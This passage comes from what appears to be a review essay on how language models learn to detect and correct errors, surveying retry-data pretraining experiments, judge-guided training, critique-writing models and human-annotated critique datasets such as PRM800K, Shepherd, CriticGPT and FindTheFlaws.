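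The most tightly controlled of these experiments come from Ye and colleagues, who conjectured that authors delete their mistakes before publishing. In 2024 they tested the effect of adding "retry data", their term for mistakes followed immediately by corrections, to a corpus. There was reason to expect little benefit, because a model that learns by predicting the next token might learn to make the mistakes, and it wasn't obvious that showing a wrong step before the right one would teach anything the right step alone would not.

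### Artificial problems with known errors

Ye and colleagues doubted that a language model could write errors and corrections reliably, so they used iGSM, a set of word problems generated by a program. Each problem lists quantities, such as the number of backpacks in a film studio, and describes how they depend on one another. The arithmetic is deliberately easy. Each calculation combines two whole numbers, and results wrap around at 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. The hard part is finding the right order, because a quantity can be calculated only once everything it depends on is known.

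Each sentence of a solution names a quantity and then calculates it. The usual mistake is to name one too early. In the pencil problem, this would mean naming the number of pencils left before calculating how many the school bought. A retry version of that solution might read: "Pencils left: *go back*. Pencils bought: 7 × 24 = 168. Pencils left: 168 − 50 = 118." In the real data, a single special token replaces the words "go back".

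Before each sentence, the program inserts a quantity that can't yet be calculated, with probability r, followed by the go-back token. It then draws again, so several errors can come in a row. The expected number of errors per step is

r / (1 − r),

which is 0.25 when r is 0.2, and 1 when r is 0.5.

These errors are very mild. Each one is retracted before it is used in a calculation, so, unlike the 148 in the pencil solution, the wrong numbers never carry into later steps. The text also never includes an explanation of why the step was wrong.

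Ye and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on two sets of problems. In the medium set, training problems have up to 15 operations and test problems have 20 to 23. In the hard set, training problems have up to 21 and test problems have 28 to 32. They report that GPT-4 and GPT-4o could not solve such problems with more than 10 operations.

All models in a comparison trained on the same number of tokens, which works out to about 39 billion for the medium set and 52 billion for the hard set. Because errors use up tokens, a model trained on retry data saw fewer problems than one trained on error-free solutions. A test answer counted as correct only if every step was correct.

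The table shows accuracy on the longest test problems, which have 23 operations in the medium set and 32 in the hard set. Some versions state the facts before the question and others state the question first.

| Error rate r | Medium, facts first (%) | Medium, question first (%) | Hard, facts first (%) | Hard, question first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 77.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
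| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| 0.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 89.3 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |

Accuracy on medium problems with the question first rose from 78.3% to 94.5%. The gains were largest on the longest problems. Every model was already at least 99% accurate on problems no longer than those in training.

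Each figure is the best of four results, from two training runs and two ways of generating answers. Each result covers 4,096 problems, so sampling error is well under one percentage point, too small to explain the 16-point rise. Small reversals, such as the drop between 0.2 and 0.4 in the last column, could easily come from differences between training runs.

### Why the models did not copy the errors

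Models make few mistakes even after training on text with an average of one error per step. Models trained at an error rate of 0.2 went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. At 0.5, they went back two to four times.

Errors are harder to predict than correct steps. Suppose two quantities can be calculated next and eight cannot yet. At an error rate of 0.5, each correct choice comes next 25% of the time and each wrong one 6.25% of the time, because the same total probability is spread over more options. A model that picks the most likely continuation will therefore pick a correct one.

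Ye and colleagues also tried masking, which leaves the wrong quantities out of the training loss so that the model isn't trained to write them. Masking reduced the number of retries but made little difference to accuracy. At an error rate of 0.5, average accuracy across all tests was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without. Models trained on retry data still wrote correct solutions with almost no unnecessary calculations, except in one variant of the test.

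The go-back token marks the step before it as wrong, and its absence marks a step as right, so learning to predict the token directly trains the model to judge steps. With masking, the model still gets this training but is no longer trained to write the wrong steps.

So the models may solve more problems because they have become better at judging their own steps. Ye and colleagues measured only the finished solutions, and didn't test whether the models could find errors in solutions they hadn't written. This would be easy to test by giving a trained model someone else's partial solution, stopping after each named quantity, and measuring the probability of the go-back token.

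### What 99% detection means

The strongest objection to the scarcity view is that a model trained only on correct solutions could detect errors with 99% accuracy. If that ability extended to the model's own mistakes, marked errors would be almost unnecessary.

The error detector is a probe, attached to the trained model, that predicts whether a given quantity can be calculated next. Its 99% accuracy is an average over all the quantities in a problem, including many that the model would never have chosen at that point. When the model had just named a quantity before it could be calculated, the probe recognized the mistake only about 60% of the time.

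Ye and colleagues argue that 60% is still impressive because the probe does better than chance. That is fair, since a probe that accepted 99% of right steps and rejected 60% of wrong ones would have a balanced F1 of about 75, compared with 50 for a coin toss. But a probe that misses 40% of wrong steps is still far from having almost mastered the skill.

The two figures differ because a model makes a mistake when a wrong step looks right to it. Its own mistakes are therefore drawn from the errors it has most trouble recognizing, while errors picked at random include many obvious ones. For the same reason, a benchmark built from inserted errors could overstate a judge's ability, which supports the decision by Pandit and colleagues not to use them.

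The probe also needed labels. The first version adjusted very few parameters but trained on half as many tokens as the model's pretraining on medium problems. A second version adjusted more parameters and reached 99% with about 98 million tokens, 0.25% of the pretraining total. This supports the idea that later training can bring out an ability that pretraining has left unexpressed, but it doesn't show that the model can use the ability without that training.

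Ye and colleagues then used the probe to correct solutions as the model wrote them. Whenever the probe detected an error, they deleted the last sentence and had the model sample another, with at most 10 retries per solution. On the longest medium problems, this raised accuracy from 78% to 80%, while pretraining on retry data raised it to as much as 95%. Beam search, which generates several solutions in parallel and keeps the most probable one, barely helped.

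They conclude that correcting errors is a separate and harder skill than detecting them. But when they replaced the probe with a perfect detector and kept the random retries, accuracy improved significantly. This makes imperfect detection a large part of the problem, since the model could often find the right step by trying again when its errors were reliably detected.

Of every 100 solutions, 22 failed. A probe that catches 60% of first mistakes could have helped fix roughly 13 of them, but the procedure fixed only 2. Many of the retries must have ended in another mistake or reached the retry limit. A model that retries until the probe flags no error will sometimes accept a wrong step that the probe can't detect.

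### Adding corrections after pretraining

A shortage of corrections in pretraining would matter less if developers could make up for it later. To test whether they can, Ye and colleagues took models trained only on error-free solutions and then trained them on retry data.

They tried two methods, full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small update to some of them, and the rank sets how complex this update can be. The table gives results for retry data with an error rate of 0.2 and no masking.

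| Training | Longest medium problems, facts first (%) | Average over all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 77.7 | 91.8 |
| Then LoRA, lowest rank | 63.3 | 85.2 |
| Then LoRA, highest rank | 78.8 | 91.8 |
| Then full fine-tuning | 88.3 | 96.9 |
| Retry data from the start | 91.6 | 96.2 |

LoRA made the models worse at low rank and barely improved them at high rank. On the medium problems, it used as many tokens as pretraining had, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. Full fine-tuning worked, but it also used as many tokens as pretraining, doubling the total. Training on retry data from the start for that same total gave about the same accuracy.

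Ye and colleagues therefore describe full fine-tuning on this scale as continued pretraining. They "strongly discourage" relying on fine-tuning to teach correction, and recommend including errors and corrections in the pretraining data.

Their results don't quite justify such firm advice. Full fine-tuning worked, so a model can learn from corrections after pretraining on error-free data, but it remains unclear how many it needs. They generated as much data as they wanted and did not look for the smallest amount that would work.

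LoRA may also have failed because of which parameters it changed. It updated only the embedding layer and two of the matrices in each attention layer. Ye and colleagues say that, given the size of their models, the highest rank is almost equivalent to full fine-tuning. Yet it did far worse than full fine-tuning, which suggests that the parts LoRA left frozen were important.

Judging may be easier to add late in training than correction. Kong and colleagues improved their judge with a few thousand annotations and repaired proofs, but they started from a model that was much larger than the ones trained only on iGSM and had been trained on broader data.

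### Corrections of steps that were not wrong

Ye and colleagues tried two easier ways to turn correct solutions into retry data, because real solutions don't come with a program that can insert a guaranteed error. One inserts a later step from the same solution too early, then retracts it. The other inserts any quantity from the problem that has not yet appeared in the solution.

Both methods sometimes retract a correct step. If a solution calculates two independent quantities, either can come first, so moving the second one forward is not a mistake, but the go-back token still marks it as one.

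| Error rate r | Guaranteed errors (%) | Later steps moved forward (%) | Any unused quantity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 74.6 | 88.9 |

These scores are averages over all tests, on which error-free pretraining scored 91.8%. At low rates, moving later steps forward worked as well as inserting guaranteed errors, which is encouraging for building such data from ordinary textbooks. At a rate of 0.5, moving steps forward made the model do much worse than if it had never seen a correction.

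This is probably because, at high rates, the go-back token follows so many sound steps that it is no longer a reliable sign of an error. If so, the accuracy of the marks matters more as their number grows, and a developer who adds many low-effort corrections to a corpus could end up with a worse model than one who adds a few.

### Checking and backtracking in web text

The iGSM experiments show how corrections can help a model trained only on iGSM data. Web text already contains some checking and correcting, so adding more might help a web-trained model less. The best test of this is Gandhi and colleagues' continued pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B on selected mathematical text.

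To build that text, Gandhi and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, sort documents from OpenWebMath by whether they showed any of four habits: checking results, abandoning failed approaches, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. They made one set from documents with these habits and a control set from documents with almost none. The same model then rewrote every document as a question, a passage of thinking and an answer. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens.

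One copy of Llama was trained on each set, and both copies then had 250 steps of reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. The copy trained on the rich set caught up with Qwen-2.5-3B, which reached about 60%, while the control copy improved only a little. Since the two sets matched in format and length, extra mathematics alone can't explain the difference.

The sets also differed in their rewriting instructions. Gandhi and colleagues told the larger model to make sure that the thinking in the rich set contained the habits, but gave no such instruction for the control set. Some of the checking that Llama learned from may therefore have come from the larger model rather than the original web pages. So the experiment supports adding text full of checking, but it doesn't show that selecting natural web pages would be enough.

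At the batch size that Hojel and colleagues used to train their base models, 8.3 million tokens would fill only about four batches. The previous section's estimates imply that an ordinary corpus may contain more critique than that, spread through trillions of other tokens. Critique may have effects when concentrated at the end of pretraining that the same text can't have when spread thinly, although this experiment didn't test different concentrations.

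Reinforcement learning seems to have been essential to the gain. It can strengthen a habit only if the model already shows that habit in some successful attempts, and the added text may supply the habit. A developer who tested the model right after pretraining might therefore see little benefit and discard the data.

In related experiments without the web text, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the solutions showed backtracking, Llama then improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. When the thinking was removed or replaced by filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%. So the benefit came from the content of the solutions rather than their added length.

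These results don't fit well with the claim that such skills have to come from pretraining, since a thousand examples after pretraining were enough. Perhaps Llama had already learned something about backtracking from its corpus and needed little further training, whereas the iGSM models' training data had contained no backtracking. Backtracking may also be easier to learn in Countdown.

One variant of the training data used only solutions that showed the right habits but ended in a wrong answer. Llama did just as well after training on these as on correct solutions, and Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits matter more than correctness. To conclude the same about judging, we would need to know whether the checks inside those solutions were correct. For example, an attempt that arrives at 1, notes that the target was 22 and gives up has a wrong answer but a correct check. Most checks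 in Countdown are of this kind, so the wrong solutions probably contained many correct checks.

This simplicity also limits how far the results apply to harder judging. Checking a Countdown answer means comparing two numbers, while checking a proof means deciding whether each step follows. As in the iGSM work, no model had to find an error in a solution it hadn't written.

### A judge that guides pretraining

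Judgments can also influence pretraining without appearing in the text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Meta in which a finished model judges what a new model writes during pretraining.

The method cuts each document into a beginning and a continuation of 128 tokens. The new model reads the beginning and writes up to 16 continuations. The judge scores them, in some versions alongside the original continuation or a rewritten one. Training makes the highest-scoring continuation more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Early in training, the original or rewritten text usually scores highest. As the new model improves, its own continuations score highest more often.

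Tan and colleagues applied this to a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already undergone ordinary pretraining. They did separate runs for quality, factual accuracy and safety.

| What the judge rewarded | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Share of comparisons won against the original model (%) | 50.0 | 86.3 |
| Factual accuracy | Average over tests of factual accuracy | 42.3 | 57.6 |
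| Safety | Average over tests of safety | 76.9 | 91.1 |

The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the rewards for quality and factual accuracy and graded many of the final tests, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce text that it scores highly. That can't explain the whole gain, because the average on standard question-answering tests, which have fixed right answers, also rose from 47.6 to 50.8 with the quality reward.

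The judge's verdicts determine which continuations the new model learns to write, but they are never part of the text it learns to predict. The method therefore gives the model no direct practice at judging, and these tests measure only its writing. A model trained this way could become much better at writing accurate text without becoming any better at spotting someone else's mistakes.

The judges provide more relevant evidence. For some runs, Tan and colleagues trained a judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. One task was to tell the original continuation of a web document from a version that a larger model had deliberately spoiled. The other was to say whether a continuation was safe. The judge was close to chance on both tasks before this training, and scored above 90% on held-out examples after 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

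This training used about 75,000 examples for quality and 3,000 for safety, with no written critiques. The judge produced its own reasoning and got a reward only if its final verdict was right. Before training, it tended to prefer whichever continuation seemed more complete, even if the other was more coherent. Training on verdicts alone corrected that, so written critiques may be less necessary than the scarcity view suggests, at least when verdicts are plentiful.

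The high score may not hold for natural errors. One model corrupted all the continuations, and its errors may follow patterns that a judge can learn to recognize but that natural errors lack.

### Models that critique their own answers

Another method in the same work, which Tan and colleagues call post-thinking, is closer to what a test of the scarcity view would need. They train a model to follow each answer with a critique and a verdict. Each text contains the problem, the attempt and the verdict, as it would in an ideal critique corpus.

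At first, a stronger model writes the critiques and the new model learns to imitate them, while it also continues to learn to write better answers. The total training loss is

L = L(answer) + ω · L(critique),

where ω sets how much weight the critiques get. In mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, a later stage drops the stronger model and rewards the new model directly whenever its verdict is right.

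Tan and colleagues had the problem with lopsided verdicts described earlier. They report that when most answers in the training data had the same label, the model "collapses to emitting a single verdict regardless of the input". They fixed this by training only on pairs of critiques, one of a good answer and one of a bad one. A corpus in which nearly all verdicts are approvals might therefore teach a model little about judging, even if it contains many verdicts.

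In the safety experiments, the model's verdicts on its own continuations agreed with an outside judge's about 89% of the time after around 100 training steps. However, a model that always answered "safe" might also score well. On one of the test sets, 68.0% of the original model's continuations were safe, and 93.4% were safe after judge-guided pretraining, so always answering "safe" would match the outside judge at about those rates.

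A better test is whether the verdicts help to choose between answers. The model wrote eight continuations and used its own verdicts to pick one, which was safe 98.2% of the time. When GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 86 times larger, picked instead, the chosen continuation was safe 99.4% of the time. Giving all eight the same verdict could not have improved the choice, though there was little room for improvement if most of them were already safe.

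The mathematical results are more informative. With eight attempts at each problem, using the model's own verdicts to choose an answer beat the average attempt by 2.0 to 8.6 percentage points on five benchmarks. But taking a vote and choosing the most common answer can also improve on the average attempt, without any judging. Weighting that vote by the verdicts added 0.7 to 2.6 points, which is a fairer measure of what judging contributed.

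Training on critiques also seems to have helped the model solve problems. An 8-billion-parameter model with post-thinking scored an average of 4.7 points higher on four mathematical benchmarks than one that had the later training without it. Tan and colleagues infer that learning to judge makes a model a better solver. If they are right, solving and judging are correlated partly because practice at judging improves solving, and the solving view has the direction of influence at least partly backward.

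The gain could also come from the extra mathematical reasoning in the critiques, the first of which were written by a stronger model, whether or not that reasoning was about errors. To rule this out, one would train a second model on the same amount of text by the same author, but with worked solutions instead of critiques.

Post-thinking is the only experiment in this section that trains a model on written critiques and then measures its verdicts, and it measures them only on the model's own answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma was more inclined to approve a wrong answer if Gemma had written it, so judging one's own work may be harder than judging others' work. But a model that has practiced only on its own mistakes might also miss mistakes it never makes. The model would have to be tested on other models' answers to find out whether it judges them better or worse than its own.

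### When a model checks too much

A model can check its answers more than is useful. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes the Metis-1.6 models, which a single researcher built from scratch at Lernex Research. The larger one, Logos, has 10.2 billion parameters and does well in mathematics for its size, but it often keeps checking an answer long after finding it.

Vollmer traces the habit to fine-tuning, not pretraining. Logos had learned from solutions written by two earlier reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528. These solutions often recount or recheck the answer four to seven times after reaching it, and Logos picked this up. On problems from the February 2026 HMMT, a mathematics competition, its median response was 42,377 tokens long, and more than a third of its responses hit the length limit before finishing.

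Vollmer proposes filtering the training solutions for the next model, Metis-1.7. The filter would reject any solution with more than two checks of its final answer. It would also reject solutions that use more than 4,096 tokens of thinking on easy problems, but keep long derivations for problems that need them.

Results from reinforcement learning on Logos suggest that removing only the useless part is hard. One stage rewarded short responses, mostly on formatting and tool-use tasks. Responses to problems from AIME, another mathematics competition, became 6.3 times shorter, and accuracy fell from 60% to 40%. After further training with more mathematics and science, Logos scored 42.42% on the HMMT problems, up from 39.39% originally, with responses less than a fifth as long, but its AIME accuracy was only 35%.

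So Logos didn't need most of the length on one competition but apparently did on the other. The HMMT scores are consistent with a test of 33 problems, in which case the improvement is a single problem. The training shortened both derivations and checks, so the results can't show how much of the lost accuracy came from less checking. Like most of the other experiments, this one measured how well the model solves problems, not how well it judges other people's answers.

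Logos also shows why the amount of checking in a corpus doesn't reliably indicate what a model can learn about errors. A solution that confirms a right answer five times contains five checks but no marked mistake. If developers keep mainly correct solutions for training, as they often do, most of the checks in them will confirm right answers. A model trained on such text gets plenty of practice at writing out checks but very little at recognizing a wrong answer.

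## Critique datasets written by people

Developers who can't find enough marked errors in web text can pay people to mark them. OpenAI and Meta built four early datasets between 2022 and 2024, mostly by hiring annotators, and other groups have since added more. All of these datasets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, and their annotators often disagreed or missed errors, but a few thousand examples have sometimes been enough to make a model a much better judge.

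### Writing critiques from scratch

Saunders and colleagues paid contractors by the hour to criticize answers about short stories, encyclopedia articles and news reports. Most of the answers were summaries by OpenAI's own models. The contractors rated each answer from 1 to 7, ranked the answers, and then listed each answer's faults, starting with the worst. A critique had to be specific and deal with a single fault, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. The contractors also graded each fault as minor, medium, major or critical, each about twice as severe as the last.

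For most critiques, the contractor also revised the answer to remove the fault. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revision puts the kingdom in Minecraft.

The contractors did not separately judge whether an answer was flawed. Saunders and colleagues counted an answer as flawless if the contractor listed no flaws, and they required at least one critique for any rating below 7. If a contractor missed an answer's only flaw, the answer was wrongly recorded as flawless. To check quality, they generally gave 5% of the tasks to ten contractors each and compared the contractors' rankings.

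The early Meta dataset trained Shepherd, a critic with 7 billion parameters. For *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) commissioned part of the data from an outside vendor, which quoted $8 per critique. The vendor's annotators were native English speakers who wrote well and had at least a high school degree. They saw a question, a correct answer and a second answer, usually written by a model, and explained any errors in the second answer. Seeing the correct answer made errors easier to identify.

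The guidelines warned annotators not to give a correction without a reason. If a solution said 48/2 is 22, for example, the comment "48/2=24" counted as a bad critique. One annotator handled each example, with some further quality assessment. Wang, Yu and colleagues then removed examples with faulty reference answers or overly complex contexts, along with two kinds of comment they found unhelpful. This left 1,317 critiques. At the quoted price, they would cost about $10,500, not counting the discarded ones.

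NVIDIA has since collected human feedback on a wider range of requests. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used it in *HelpSteer3* to train one model that comments on an answer and another that edits the answer in response. Generating more drafts, comments and edits raised scores on Arena Hard, a test of open-ended answers. These scores measure the final answers, so they can't show how accurate the comments were.

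### Finding critiques in forums

Most of Shepherd's roughly 8,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange and Reddit. Wang, Yu and colleagues treated each post as a question, the top-level comments as answers and the replies to those comments as possible critiques. They used only 16 of Reddit's nearly 140,000 active forums, mostly ones where people ask for expert answers, such as r/AskHistorians and r/AskPhysics.

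Good pairs of questions and answers were fairly easy to find, but a large part of the data had no suitable critique. Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore applied several filters:

- They looked for replies containing phrases such as "wrong", "disagree" or "you're right", and for replies after which the author edited the answer.
- If a reply said that the answer was wrong, it needed a vote score above 2 and above the answer's own score. If it suggested improvements to a mostly right answer, the thresholds were 10 for the answer and 2 for the reply.
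- They kept only the highest-scoring critique from each post, and dropped offensive replies, replies with links or images, and replies that only asked another question.

Wang, Yu and colleagues collected about 6,700 critiques from the forums but don't report how many threads they started with, so the exact yield is unknown. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* tracked 3.55 million answers on Stack Exchange alone. If Wang, Yu and colleagues searched that whole network, they kept a critique for fewer than 1 answer in 500, and counting the Reddit answers would lower that share further. But they may have searched only part of the network or stopped once they had enough critiques.

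The filters must also have removed many good critiques. A correct objection that few people read may never get three votes, and many critiques contain none of the listed phrases. The yield is therefore a poor estimate of how much critique the forums contain, but a better estimate of how much a developer can find with little effort. If only critiques that pass such filters count, the previous estimate, which assumed that 1% of forum text criticizes an answer, is probably too high.

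Even the critiques that remained vary in quality. One reply in the training data corrects an answer about the Internet Explorer browser and ends "Someone pls kill IE". Wang, Yu and colleagues found the forum data more diverse and informative than the commissioned critiques, though less formal. Shepherd improved as they added 100, 600 and then about 1,300 commissioned critiques to the forum data. They used GPT-4 to score the results on only 52 questions, so this trend is suggestive at best.

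Shepherd and Alpaca share a base model, so comparing them shows more clearly what the critique data added as a whole. Alpaca's training data consisted of 52,000 general instructions. It tended to praise every answer, and most of its verdicts were wrong. In a test with human raters, Shepherd's critiques had a win rate of 72.4% against Alpaca's. Shepherd still gave wrong verdicts more often than ChatGPT did.

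### Marking steps and whole proofs

Step-level labels are quicker to give than written critiques, so annotators can produce many more of them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes PRM800K, for which people labeled a GPT-4-based model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the labels stop at the first wrong step. Neutral covers steps that are subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, but no explanations of why a step is wrong.

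To avoid spending annotators' time on obvious errors, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them solutions that reached a wrong final answer but that the current judge rated highly. Each of these solutions therefore contained at least one mistake that the judge had missed. In a later simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

Lightman and colleagues also compared step-level labels with labels for whole solutions. Paying people to label the same solutions in several ways would have cost too much, so they used a large judge trained on PRM800K instead. They then trained small judges on the same solutions, using one kind of label for each judge, and had each judge pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. Judges trained on step-level labels picked a correct solution more often at every training set size.

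This experiment measures how well a model judges, which most of the pretraining experiments don't. It supports the argument that a model learns more from being shown where an error is than from a verdict alone. It doesn't show whether adding a written reason would help further.

Expert verdicts on hard problems can still be useful. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains over 5,000 model-written proofs that people graded, including some for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. After training on this data, an 8-billion-parameter model matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at judging whether a proof was correct and came close to GPT-5. Kong and colleagues got a similar result with a somewhat smaller dataset.

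The small model had probably learned most of what it needed before training on the 5,000 graded examples, which seem too few on their own to teach it to read proofs. The grades probably taught it to apply what it already knew to judging.

### Inserting errors on purpose

An annotator who reads an ordinary answer may not know how many errors it has. So for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also had to confirm that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this strictly.

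Each contractor then compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, left out serious problems, invented problems or dwelt on trivial ones. McAleese and colleagues collected these ratings over several months and used them to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family.

When raters know where a bug is, they only have to check whether a critique mentions it. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug. Training on critiques of unmodified code produced worse critics. However, contractors rated their own bug descriptions too generously, and independent raters usually gave those descriptions lower scores.

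CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than the ChatGPT model it was compared with, although both started from the same checkpoint. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching its performance without the critique data would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining compute. This is some of the best evidence that critique data can teach a model an ability that it would gain only slowly from ordinary pretraining. But the estimate is a simple extrapolation, and the test used the same kind of inserted bugs as the training data.

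Inserted bugs were also, on average, more severe and harder for people to find than the natural bugs in a second test set. The second set contains only bugs that a human rater had already noticed, and any dataset collected this way will underrepresent the errors that people tend to miss.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a similar method for graduate-level science questions. A model drafted flawed solutions, and experts, most with doctorates, revised 165 of 198 to make the errors subtler. They aimed for solutions that would fool a non-expert with a calculator and internet access. The first error still had to be clear enough that other experts would agree on where it was.

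### Checking critiques that models wrote

As models get better at writing critiques, people can check those critiques instead of writing their own. Contractors for Saunders and colleagues already did some of this checking, and the training data includes 41,724 judgments of whether a critique was helpful.

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools. Judge models reviewed records of agents handling retail customer service and data analysis, flagging steps they judged wrong and explaining why. Three data scientists, each with over ten years of experience, then assessed 1,131 of these critiques across 225 records.

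The data scientists fully accepted 555 critiques, or 49%. They found that another 289 flagged a real error but explained it badly, and 287 flagged a step that should not have been flagged. A benchmark that checked only whether the judge had flagged the right step would have counted the 289 badly explained critiques as successes.

Annotators took about 20 minutes to check each customer service record and about 30 to check each data analysis record, or a little over four minutes per critique. The method is fast, but it can't reveal errors that every judge missed, because Pisupati and colleagues showed the annotators only records in which some judge had flagged an error and asked them to assess only the flagged steps. The data can therefore teach a judge to raise fewer false alarms, but not to detect more errors.

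### Size and cost

The table compares the main datasets. FindTheFlaws has two rows because one of its five parts, CELS, has labels on single sentences.

| Dataset | Answers judged | Annotators | Unit of annotation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary critiques (2022) | Mostly model-written summaries | Hourly contractors | Written critique | About 39,000, including test sets |
| PRM800K (2023) | Model-written mathematics solutions | Paid labelers | Step-level label | About 800,000 |
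| Shepherd (2023) | Forum answers and mostly model-written answers | Forum users and a vendor's annotators | Written critique | About 8,000 |
| CriticGPT (2024) | Model-written Python code | Contractors with Python experience | Description of an inserted bug, plus ratings of critiques | Several months of collection |
| FindTheFlaws, CELS (2025) | Model-written arguments in law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | Lawyers, doctors and Lojban speakers | Sentence label with an explanation of any flaw | 4,843 sentences |
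| FindTheFlaws, other parts (2025) | Solutions and arguments in medicine, science, mathematics and code | Mostly experts in each field | Verdict or described error | 1,253 questions |
| Open Proof Corpus (2025) | Model-written proofs | Human graders | Graded proof | Over 5,000 |
| Counsel (2026) | Model-written critiques of agents | Three data scientists | Judgment of a critique | 1,131 |

The OpenAI summary dataset and Shepherd together contain about 47,000 written critiques. A large web corpus contains over 200 times as many, based on the earlier estimate of 10 million. At 100 tokens each, the 47,000 critiques would fill slightly more than two of the training batches that Hojel and colleagues used for their base models.

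Buying 10 million critiques at Shepherd's price would cost $80 million, but critiques of difficult answers cost much more because they take longer to write. Saunders and colleagues found that each additional critique of a summary was associated with about one extra minute of work. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review a Python program. At that rate, 10 million reviews would take over 8 million hours, which is about a year of full-time work for 4,000 people. Clinicians working on *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, and the experts hired by Pandit and colleagues averaged over two and a half hours per solution.

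The web is therefore a far cheaper source of critique in bulk. The human datasets are better suited to a short, concentrated stage of training, where the results with proofs and code suggest that a modest number of good examples can have a large effect.

### How often annotators disagree

At least two people with relevant expertise reviewed every sentence in CELS, and how often they disagreed varied by field. In surgical medicine, at least one reviewer objected to 1,077 sentences, and both objected to 598 of those (56%). For Lojban, where reviewers judged grammar, the share was 78%. Recchia and colleagues labeled the sentences that only one reviewer had flagged as ambiguous and left them out of their tests. This makes the tests fairer, but it may also remove some real errors that only one reviewer caught.

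Another part of *FindTheFlaws* has 319 medical exam questions that GPT-4 found difficult. For 97 of them (30%), neither of two clinicians chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues marked these questions as unreliable because the disagreement could have come from mistakes by the clinicians, errors in the answer key, or differences between British and American practice. Zheng and colleagues discarded a similar share of the ProcessBench solutions.

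Reviewers' expectations can also affect their verdicts. Before the last 170 medical questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model had answered only 20% of the set correctly, according to the key. After that, the agreement of one clinician, who reviewed all the questions, with the model fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and that clinician agreed with the key more often. The clinicians who shared the second review showed no such change. The questions before and after the warning were different, but the result suggests that people, like models, can rely on a base rate when they aren't sure.

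Agreement is higher when the task is narrower. The three annotators for Counsel reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure with the same scale as kappa. They only had to choose one of three labels for an error that a judge had already pointed out. The figure comes from 15 records, and one person annotated each of the other records.

People find it harder to agree on an explanation. When an argument about a program reached the right verdict through bad reasoning, an expert reviewer identified the same problem as the reference annotation only 26.4% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from using a model to compare the explanations. But a critic trained on one expert's explanations would probably learn some preferences that other experts don't share.

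### Errors that people miss

Disagreement at least warns that a label may be wrong. When every annotator overlooks an error, the dataset records a confident approval.

Contractors working for Saunders and colleagues found about 50% more faults when they could see a model's critiques. If the extra faults were real, people working alone had missed at least a third of what they could have found. The problem was even clearer with code. McAleese and colleagues' contractors caught far fewer inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, despite reporting a median of five years' Python experience. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They don't claim that the contractors represent the best human reviewers.

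CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless". Most of those tasks didn't involve code, so they were outside the field the critic was trained on.

The medical questions show roughly how often a single expert misses errors. In the comparison by Recchia and colleagues, a clinician accepted 91.9% of the correct answers but rejected only 44.4% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of about 60. The clinician's description of the error matched the reference for only 34.4% of the flawed answers tested. These questions were unusually hard, but Claude Opus 4.8 showed a similarly strong tendency to approve advanced proofs.

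A model trained to imitate such verdicts could therefore learn to approve flawed answers, even from thousands of examples. Critique on the web probably has the same problem, since its writers seldom spend 29 minutes on an answer. Inserting errors into answers avoids part of the problem because the annotator knows of at least one error in each altered answer, although the original may contain others.

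### Which fields the datasets cover

Most of this data concerns mathematics, code or everyday text. PRM800K and the Open Proof Corpus contain only mathematics, and the CriticGPT data is mostly Python. Shepherd's commissioned critiques look more varied, though 431 of the 1,317 are about grade-school word problems. Counsel covers customer service and data analysis, and Pisupati and colleagues caution that it may not generalize to other kinds of agent.

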